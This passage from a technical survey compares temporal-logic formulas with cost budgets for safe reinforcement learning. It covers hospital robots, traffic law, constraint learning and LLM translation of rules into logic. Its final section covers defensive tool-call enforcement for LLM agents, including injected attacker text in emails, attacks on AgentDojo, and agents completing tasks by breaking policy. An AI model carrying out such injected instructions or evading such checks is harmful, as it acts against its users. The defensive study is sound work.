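| Second | Students on a course about agents, 2023 | 22 | 21 | 16 |
| Second | Students on the same course, 2024 | 18 | 25 | 16 |
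| Second | Embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 31 | 66 | 48 |
| Second | Embedded-systems students, after the lecture | 24 | 63 | 39 |

The questions varied between groups, so small differences mean little. But every group made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them, and the written formula determines what an agent learns.

In the first study, the most common writing error was leaving out "always". If a designer writes R3 as low → F≤20 charger, without the G, the rule applies only to a warning at step 0, so a robot can ignore every later warning and still satisfy it. About half of the 57 students also misread "until" as "weak until". A designer who makes the same mistake could write R2 as ¬ward U disinfect, which is too strong.

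Some of these errors come from ambiguous English. In the group of 57, 18 wrong formulas were correct under a reading the researchers had not intended. For example, "Blue will turn on" may or may not imply that the blue light is off now. The symposium attendees had only 15 minutes at first, and fewer than half of them claimed to know the finite-run logic. Teaching may help, since 92 per cent of the answers on ordinary LTL from the 2023 agents class were correct after a lecture. Neither study asked anyone to write a cost function, so the results do not show that formulas are more error-prone than cost functions.

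### Choosing weights and limits

When there are several rules, a designer often combines their costs into a weighted sum. In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the combined cost and limit are

c = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … and d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …,

where rule i has cost cᵢ, limit dᵢ and a fixed weight wᵢ. Suppose the hospital gives a weight of 10 to hitting a person and 1 to entering the ward before disinfecting. One collision then counts the same as ten contaminated visits. That is a judgement about harm, and no amount of training will reveal whether it is right.

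A combined limit also lets the agent break one rule more often than intended if it breaks another less often. Suppose the hospital would accept 0.01 collisions and 0.1 contaminated visits per shift. The combined limit is 10 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.2, so a robot that never contaminates the ward can have 0.02 collisions per shift, twice the intended number. Separate limits prevent this, and the paper's training algorithm uses them, although its convergence analysis uses the combined cost. The paper's costs also include requirements to reach a goal, which keep adding cost until the agent meets them. Under a combined limit, slow progress and collisions would therefore count toward the same total.

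Formulas still require such judgements. Setting a single probability threshold for R1 and R2 together means counting a fall down the stairs and a contaminated visit as equally bad.

Limits are often set by convention. Other benchmarks adopted the Safety Gym limit of 25, and 0.99 is a conventional satisfaction probability. A hospital could instead derive its limit from the harm it would accept. If it tolerates one stairwell entry in ten years and the robot works 1,000 shifts a year, the probability of entry must be at most 0.0001 per shift. The same number can serve as a budget if only the first entry in each shift has a cost.

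Designers may also choose a limit by trying several and keeping the one that works best. In the paper's driving experiments, the collision rate was 0.229 with a cost limit of 0.001 and 0.170 with a limit 100 times looser, a difference well within the variation between training runs. A limit chosen this way is a tuning parameter and no longer represents how much harm the designer considers acceptable.

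### What an auditor can check

Software can analyse a formula without a model of the environment. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) uses the tool Spot to check that at least one run satisfies a formula and at least one violates it. These checks catch contradictions and rules that exclude nothing, but the faulty traffic formula passes both.

Comparing two formulas is more informative. Spot can test whether any run satisfies one but not the other. Suppose two engineers write R2 independently, one with "until" and the other with "weak until". A run in which the robot never disinfects itself and never enters the ward satisfies only the "weak until" formula. Once the engineers see that run, they can ask the hospital whether it is acceptable.

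An auditor can see from a cost function how the weights trade one harm against another, and can recalculate the total for any recorded run. But the auditor cannot tell from the costs and the limit which policies will pass in a particular building. Failures are also harder to diagnose than with a safety formula, where a monitor identifies the step at which the robot broke the rule. When a total exceeds the limit, someone has to break it down by rule and step to find out much about what went wrong.

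Temporal-logic specifications and cost budgets both need a separate test of the detectors. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a classifier misses the stairwell in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, an auditor needs about 300 independent stairwell frames without a miss. Consecutive frames from one video are not independent, so the test needs different staircases, camera angles and lighting.

### Learning the rule from examples

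People can sometimes recognise unsafe behaviour without being able to give an exact threshold. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, learn the threshold and the policy together. The designer supplies an STL formula with blanks for the unknown numbers, such as "speed never exceeds __", along with ten safe runs and ten unsafe ones. The method then repeats four steps:

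1. A search algorithm fills in the blanks so that the formula separates the safe runs from the unsafe ones as well as possible.
2. The agent trains with a cost of 1 for each step that violates this formula, and a cost limit of zero.
3. An expert labels 50 runs of the new policy as safe or unsafe.
4. The program adds these runs to the data, and stops if enough of them were safe.

The result is both a formula and a cost function learned from labels. Yifru and Baheri tested the method on three simulated tasks. The misclassification rate in the table is the average of two error rates, one for safe runs and one for unsafe runs.

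| Task | Unknown numbers | Labelled runs, approximately | Misclassification rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling between two boundaries | 2 | 470 | 2.5 |
| Reaching goals among eight hazards | 16 | 870 | 5.3 |
| Running under a speed limit | 1 | 320 | 0 |

The learned rules had some sizeable errors despite these low rates. In the running task, the learned speed limit was 3.35 and the true one was 3.21. The formula still classified every run correctly, presumably because no labelled run had a top speed between the two. An agent rewarded for running faster has an incentive to run at speeds in that gap. In the hazard task, each hazard had a radius of 0.4, but the learned centre of one was 0.6 from its true position, so the learned circle covered only about 14 per cent of the real hazard. Agents trained on the learned rule finished with an average cost of 24 per episode, compared with 5 for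 agents given the true rule and 49 for unconstrained agents.

In the tests, a program also generated the labels from the true rule, so the labels had none of the mistakes and disagreements of real experts. The method needs unsafe runs, which in a hospital could mean actual falls, and it cannot learn a rule about a quantity that the designer left out of the formula. Yifru and Baheri acknowledge that the method does not guarantee a safe policy.

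Demonstrations don't require unsafe runs, but they leave the rule ambiguous. If all the examples are acceptable, they fit any sufficiently loose rule, including one that allows everything. Yifru and Baheri describe earlier work that deals with this by preferring formulas that fit the examples tightly. That can make a rule too strict. If nurses never drive the robot faster than 0.8 metres per second, the tightest speed limit that fits is 0.8, even if 1.0 would be safe.

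Learning a cost function from demonstrations raises the same difficulty. People may avoid a corridor because it is dangerous or because they have no reason to go there. A shortcut that nobody takes is better evidence of a rule, because taking it would save time.

### Translating English into temporal logic

A designer can also describe a rule in English and have a language model write the formula. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested six models on 15 requirements from real software documents, with five attempts at each, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. On the first attempt, accuracy ranged from 63 per cent for GPT 5-mini to 83 per cent for GPT 5.2. Within five attempts, each model produced at least one correct formula for 87 to 93 per cent of the requirements, but someone still has to identify it. Newer models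 have since replaced the strongest of the six.

Only two of the errors were mistakes of syntax, which software would catch. In 23 cases, the formula could be true even though the system had violated the requirement. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, e and h. GPT 5-mini wrote

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p),

where a means that automatic control is selected and p that the override is permitted. This formula requires the override to be available in normal conditions, but it does not forbid the override under e or h. The missing part is G((e ∨ h) → ¬p). Across all six models, only 17 per cent of attempts at this requirement were correct.

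Quansah and Bonnah trained a model specifically for translation and rewarded it for formulas that passed the two Spot checks. On new examples, 86 per cent of its formulas passed, but only 28 per cent had the same meaning as the reference formula. The 28 per cent figure is not directly comparable with Newcomb and Ochoa's scores, because they accepted any reasonable reading of the English. Still, the gap between the two percentages shows that passing the checks is weak evidence that a formula has the right meaning.

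Matching words to the right labels is a separate difficulty. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, tested systems on this in three simulated settings. In the warehouse setting, for instance, a system has to work out that "long chair" refers to the label *bench*. The best system translated every sentence correctly when placeholders replaced such phrases, but its accuracy fell to between 46 and 60 per cent when it also had to find the phrases and match them to labels. The matching relied on small, older language models, so current ones may do better.

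English and colleagues also provide two example runs for each sentence, one that satisfies the rule and one that violates it. The best system's formulas gave the right result on both runs in 46 to 61 per cent of cases, almost the same as their accuracy when compared directly with the reference formulas. Checking only the satisfying run would have overstated their accuracy, since 71 to 80 per cent of the formulas accepted it. A designer who cannot read LTL can still describe a run that should fail, such as a car crossing on red just before the light turns green, which the faulty traffic formula accepts.

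## Which safety requirements suit which form

Once a designer has reliable labels and knows how much harm is acceptable, they still have to choose a form for each rule. The choice depends mainly on whether the rule concerns a single event, the order or timing of events, or an amount.

### Forbidden events

For R1, requiring G ¬stairwell with probability at least 1 − δ per shift is equivalent to an undiscounted budget of δ on first entries, so the value of δ matters far more than the choice of form. The limit of 0.0001 derived earlier for a single robot would allow a fleet of 50 robots about five entries a year.

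Neither version measures how bad the event is. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 19 driving rules, measures this by giving most rules a violation score as well as a formula. One rule requires that the car's outline never overlap that of a pedestrian or cyclist. Its score is the kinetic energy the car loses plus the kinetic energy the other person gains. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, a collision at 50 kilometres per hour scores roughly 100 times as much as one at 5. A budget on this score alone would treat a hundred low-speed collisions as equal to one that could kill someone. It is safer to limit the probability of any collision and use the score to compare policies that meet that limit.

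### Order and permission

R2 suits a formula, ¬ward W disinfect, because it forbids the robot from entering the ward until it has disinfected itself. A total cost doesn't capture this order unless the cost depends on a record of the disinfection. For example, if entering the ward has a cost of 1, disinfecting has a cost of −1, and the limit on the total is zero, the robot could enter the ward first and disinfect itself on the way out.

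German traffic law contains a rule of the same form. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff) includes the green-arrow sign, which lets drivers turn right at a red light after stopping. While the light is red, the rule for a right turn is ¬turn W stopped. The record of having stopped has to reset at each junction, or one stop would permit every later turn.

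The formula does not distinguish a car that rolls through at walking pace from one that never slows down. If the difference matters, the designer can keep the automaton to detect the violation and make its cost depend on speed.

### Deadlines and recurring duties

For R3, the formula is G(low → F≤20 charger), and the equivalent budget assigns a cost of 1 when the robot misses the deadline. Assigning a cost to every late step also measures how late the robot is, but a limit of 2 late steps per shift on average permits a 40-step delay in one shift out of twenty. That delay would strand a robot whose battery lasts only 10 steps past the deadline, while a two-step delay in every shift would do no harm. The hospital could set a strict probability threshold for meeting a 30-step deadline and a looser budget for lateness beyond 20 steps.

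Traffic law has deadlines as well. In 2020, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, formalised rules for German motorways. A car must keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but if another driver cuts in, it has a fixed time t to restore the gap. In simplified form, the rule is

G((vehicle ahead in lane ∧ no cut-in began within the last t seconds) → safe distance).

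This formula suspends the requirement after a cut-in, so a monitor can check each moment from the past alone. A designer can rewrite R3 in the same way, to require that there is never a moment when a warning sounded 20 steps ago and the robot has not reached the charger since. The past version needs the same memory, but some people may find it easier to check against a recording.

For R4, the bounded version, G F≤500 charger, would almost always suit a hospital better than G F charger. A budget could instead require an average of at least two visits per shift, with no timer, but the robot could make both in the first ten minutes. Yüksel and colleagues used the bounded form in their charging task. When several schedules of visits are feasible, their controller prioritizes those with fewer repeat visits, which leaves the agent more time for its main job.

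A condition the robot can measure is sometimes a better rule than a recurring duty. A hospital, for example, wants its robot to charge regularly because a robot with a flat battery blocks the corridor. Manganaris and colleagues mention warehouse robots that must stay close enough to a charging station for their current battery level. This requirement can be written as G(energy needed to reach the charger ≤ energy left), a safety formula with no timer. It adapts to an ageing battery, unlike a rule to charge at least once every 500 steps. A duty to inspect a fire door every hour has no equivalent condition to measure, so it needs a time window.

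### Totals and frequencies

R5 suits a budget on expected total wear. If the state includes a running total, a formula could require that the wear so far never exceed d, but that would forbid a heavy day followed by several quiet ones, even though the floor ends up in the same condition as it would if the wear were spread evenly.

An average limit suits floor wear because one floor bears all of it, but it is wrong when different people bear the harm. For example, a robot can meet an average limit of five minutes of noise per patient per night by disturbing one patient in twenty for 100 minutes and the rest not at all. Noise exposure therefore needs a limit for each patient. Energy use similarly needs a limit for each run, because a robot cannot use tomorrow's battery charge tonight.

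Chang and colleagues measure passenger comfort by totals. Three of their rules minimise the summed jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and the summed acceleration along and across the direction of travel, so no single jolt counts as a violation. They also have a rule about staying near the centre of the lane, and note that a threshold on the deviation would turn it into a formula. But deviations below the threshold would then go unpenalised, so with a threshold of 30 centimetres, a car could drive 29 centimetres off centre indefinitely.

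A limit on how often something happens is a budget with a cost of 1 per occurrence. One rule in *ScenicRules* counts the steps at which the car is not fully inside its lane. A hospital might let its robot call the visitors' lift an average of three times per 100 steps. The drawback is that the robot could save up its calls and make them all during visiting hours.

A formula can permit at most three calls in every window of 100 steps, but its automaton needs about 160,000 states to track when the recent calls happened. A simpler compromise is to count calls in fixed blocks of 100 steps and reset the count at the end of each block. This takes only a counter and a clock but allows six calls in quick succession across a block boundary. If the hospital cares only about the long-run fraction, it needs a budget, because no finite automaton can check that fraction.

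### Graded harm

For R6, the designer can use either the robustness of G(distance − 2 ≥ 0), which depends on the robot's closest approach, or a cost that grows as the robot gets closer and adds up over time. The two can rank the same runs in opposite orders, as in the earlier example of near misses.

Chang and colleagues scored the clearance between vehicles in two ways, by the worst violation and by the sum of all violations. They compared the results with a dataset of 92 driving scenarios in which people had chosen between pairs of trajectories. Using the sum instead of the worst violation changed the preferred trajectory in only six pairs, and agreement with people barely changed, from 80.97 to 80.92 per cent. Judging whether a car was on the correct side of the road by its centre point instead of its whole outline had a larger effect, changing 69 preferences and reducing agreement to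 78.95 per cent.

In that dataset, the definition of a label mattered more than the choice between a maximum and a sum. This may not hold for R6. The rule ordering used with that dataset ranks collisions above clearance, so clearance decides only some of the comparisons, but it may be the main concern in a hospital corridor.

A graded score also has to keep rising as the situation gets worse. The area of a car outside the road boundary stops growing once the whole car is off the road, so Chang and colleagues add the squared distance from the road. For R6, a designer could combine the two forms by requiring a minimum distance of 0.3 metres with high probability and adding a cost that rises as the distance falls from 2 metres to 0.3.

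### Exceptions in traffic law

The motorway rules by Maierhofer and colleagues show what happens when a requirement comes with exceptions. They worked from German regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers, and evaluated the rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. One rule forbids driving faster than vehicles in the lanes to the left. It has three exceptions:

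- The vehicle on the left is in a queue, slow-moving traffic or congestion, and the car is only slightly faster.
- A broad lane marking separates the two.
- The car is on an access ramp and traffic on the main carriageway is flowing freely.

The formula lists the exceptions as alternatives joined by "or". A cost function can also be zero in the same three cases, so exceptions alone do not favour either form. The formula's advantage is that people can compare it with the law clause by clause. Maierhofer and colleagues also restate each rule in precise everyday language first, so that lawyers can check it before anyone writes the formula. Someone still has to decide how many kilometres per hour "slightly faster" means.

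No list of exceptions is complete. The intersection rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers, so a car that an officer waves through a red light would break the formal rule. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) argues that listing every combination of conflicting rules is cumbersome and often intractable. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes two alternatives. Early work used deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions, in which a driver may sometimes break an obligation with justification. Later work ranks the rules, so a car breaks a less important one when it cannot obey them all.

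### Combining a formula with a budget

A hospital can use different forms for different rules. In *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, Kalagarla, Low and colleagues (2024) maximise reward subject to a finite-run formula holding with probability at least 1 − δ. On the product MDP, this problem becomes a linear program (an optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints) whose unknowns are the entries of the occupancy measure. A budget on floor wear is also linear in those entries, so it adds only one inequality.

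Suppose the robot makes 40 deliveries per shift and can take a ramp or a longer route each time. Each trip by the ramp causes 1 unit of wear and has a 0.0002 risk of slipping into the stairwell. Each trip by the long route causes 2 units and has no risk. If the hospital accepts a 0.004 risk per shift under R1, the robot can use the ramp for up to 20 deliveries. If R5 limits wear to 65 units, the robot has to use the ramp for at least 15. Any number of ramp trips from 15 to 20 satisfies both rules.

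This calculation requires known transition probabilities. Without them, the designer could enforce R1 and R2 with a shield and R5 with a rising penalty. The shield should be active while the robot learns to meet the wear budget, because its detours also wear the floor. A robot trained without the shield could meet its budget in training and exceed it once the shield is on.

Kalagarla and colleagues also consider two agents with a shared reward. Planning for both at once multiplies their state spaces, so each agent instead plans separately, assuming the other will satisfy its own formula with high probability. In their tests, this gave nearly optimal rewards and made the planning problems about a tenth of the size.

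### When no policy satisfies every rule

If the wear limit in the example falls to 55 units, the robot needs at least 25 ramp trips to make all 40 deliveries, more than R1 permits. It can still obey both rules by making about 37 deliveries. Prohibitions and budgets cannot conflict as long as a parked robot satisfies them all. A conflict requires a rule that makes the robot act, such as R3, R4 or an order to make all 40 deliveries.

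No policy is acceptable under such an order, and linear-programming software will report this. Training with a rising penalty won't, and the growing penalties can look like slow learning. Yüksel and colleagues avoid some conflicts by starting each training episode only from positions where the required visits are feasible. A robot at work cannot choose its starting position so freely, so the designer has to decide in advance which rule to relax.

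It makes more sense here to keep R1 at its threshold and then get as close as possible to the wear limit than to give R1 strict priority over R5. The robot then makes 20 trips by each route and causes 60 units of wear, 5 over the limit. Under strict priority, it would take the long route every time and cause 80 units of wear to remove a risk that the hospital had already accepted.

Ranking is more useful when a vehicle has to choose which rule to break. In an example from Halder and colleagues, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, so a car cannot both stay in its lane and make progress. Of their five trajectories, the one that ranks highest leaves the lane, passes without a collision and returns. Another makes more progress but ranks lower because it never returns to the lane.

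A single cost can reproduce such a ranking within one run if each rule is counted only as kept or broken. Chang and colleagues give each rule a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of lower-ranked rules. In their four-rule example, a collision has a weight of 8 and the other violations have weights of 4, 1 and 1, so a collision outweighs the other three combined.

Averaging over runs does not preserve the ranking, however. A policy that collides in one run out of ten, and breaks no other rule, has an average score of 0.8. A policy that never collides but always passes too close on the right has a score of 1. With a budget of 0.9, the first policy is within the limit and the second exceeds it. To keep collisions rare, the designer has to give them a separate limit.

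When violations come in degrees, weights can fail even within a single run, and Halder and colleagues note that in general no single score preserves a strict ranking. Ranking exact amounts strictly would often be undesirable too, since a car would make any detour to gain a millimetre of clearance. Their method rounds each violation to one of a few levels and joins the levels into one binary number, with the most important rule first. With three rules and four levels each, the worst violation of both lower rules gives 001111, or 15, while the mildest nonzero level for the top rule gives 010000, or 16. An ordinary optimiser can minimise this number, and differences too small to change a level count as ties.

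People seem to agree with such rankings most of the time. The ranking by Chang and colleagues matched human preferences in 80.9 per cent of pairs, and the median person matched the group's overall preference in about 84 per cent. Tuning the ranking separately for each scenario raised agreement to 86 per cent. In one scenario, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The original ranking favoured changing lanes to give them more room, but most people wanted the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suggest that it mattered who had caused the violation. Neither a distance formula nor a distance cost records this.

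There is less evidence that agents can learn to follow a ranking. In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) ranked three German motorway rules, with safe distance first, no-overtaking signs second and speed relative to the left lane third. They used robustness as a reward but trained on each rule separately, so their experiments did not test the ranking.

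Huang and colleagues' results illustrate the value of looking ahead. A car that plans only two seconds into the future may be beside a long truck when it reaches a no-overtaking sign, with no room to move back. The learned value estimates began to fall about 70 metres before the sign, compared with 50 metres for a planner that did not learn. However, estimates for the speed rule were unstable, and the researchers do not report how often the cars broke the rules.

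### Language-model agents

Harmful text is rarely easy to label, because the same sentence may be harmless in a novel and dangerous as advice. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that constraints on language are too complex and context-dependent to write easily by hand, and proposes learning them from data.

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies a cost budget to this problem. It extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), Safe RLHF trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness. It then maximises expected helpfulness while using a rising penalty to keep expected harmfulness below a limit.

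The limit applies to an average over requests and answers. If harmfulness runs from 0 to 10 and the limit is 0.1, a model could give the worst possible answer to one request in a hundred and still comply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces this limit with one that must hold with high confidence, and tests it on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. As with the high-probability guarantees discussed earlier, this confidence is not the share of answers that are harmless. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another method, RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of only the average.

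Language models also act through tools, such as functions that read an order or send a payment. Each tool call is a discrete event that software can record exactly, so tool calls suit rules about sequence and permission. "No payment before approval" is written ¬pay W approve, the same form as R2.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each proposed tool call against temporal rules before the call runs. One rule requires a customer-service agent to identify the customer before opening an order. The order must also exist and belong to that customer, so calling the identification tool is not enough. If a call would break a rule, the language model has to generate another.

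| Model | Compliance without Agent-C, % | Compliance with Agent-C, % | Tasks completed without Agent-C, % | Tasks completed with Agent-C, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4 | 100 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5 | 83.7 | 100 | 66.1 | 70.6 |

Newer models have replaced both. The perfect compliance is expected from a system that blocks every rule-breaking call, and it does not show that the rules cover everything they should. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy, so part of the increase may come from tasks that the unrestricted agents finished by breaking a rule.

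Fixed rules work less well for a general assistant. Sending money is correct when the user asked for a refund, but it is theft when the user only asked for an inbox summary. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a new policy for each request. The model is given only the request and the tools' documentation, so an attacker's text in an email cannot influence it. If the user asks to refund last week's sender, the policy can require the agent to list the transactions first and then pay only a sender and an amount from that list. An automaton tracks the agent's tool calls and blocks any that the policy does not permit.

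Agents with Sapien completed nearly as many tasks as unrestricted ones, within a few percentage points. To test security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and checked whether the policy would permit any sequence of calls that carried out the attack. The policies ruled out 93 to 95 per cent of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, they ruled out 62 to 85 per cent, about twice as many as a plain list of permitted tools did.

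Sapien enforces safety but not liveness, so it doesn't prevent an attacker from persuading the agent to stop working, since an agent that stops makes no forbidden call. Some conditions are also hard to check exactly, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. For these, a policy can query another language model for a yes-or-no answer, which makes its decision depend on a learned judgement, as in Safe RLHF.

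An agent that can spend money may need both a temporal-logic specification and a cost budget. The specification can require approval before each payment, while the budget limits total spending. The budget should hold in every run, because an agent could keep its average spending across runs low and still empty one customer's account.

### Matching requirements to forms

| Kind of requirement | Preferred form | Reason |
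|---|---|---|
| Forbidden event (R1) | Safety formula with a probability threshold, or a budget on the first violation | The two are equivalent, so the threshold matters most |
| Order and permission (R2) | Safety formula | Whether an action is allowed depends on earlier events |
| Deadline (R3) | Time-bounded formula, with a cost for lateness if needed | An average can hide one dangerous delay |
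| Recurring duty (R4) | Formula with a maximum gap, or a limit on a measured quantity such as battery reserve | "Infinitely often" permits gaps of any length |
| Shared wear (R5) | Budget on the expected total | Only the combined amount matters |
| Energy, spending or personal exposure | Budget in every run or for every person | One person or battery cannot offset another's excess |
| Frequency | Budget on the average rate, or a windowed formula if bunching is harmful | Finite automata cannot check long-run fractions |
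| Graded harm (R6) | Robustness for the worst moment, or a graded cost for harm that accumulates | A true-or-false verdict ignores severity |
| Rule with exceptions | Formula | People can compare it with the written law |
| Rules that may conflict | Separate limits and an explicit ranking | A weighted average can trade collisions for minor violations |
| Harm without a crisp label | Budget on a learned cost | Nobody can write an exact condition |
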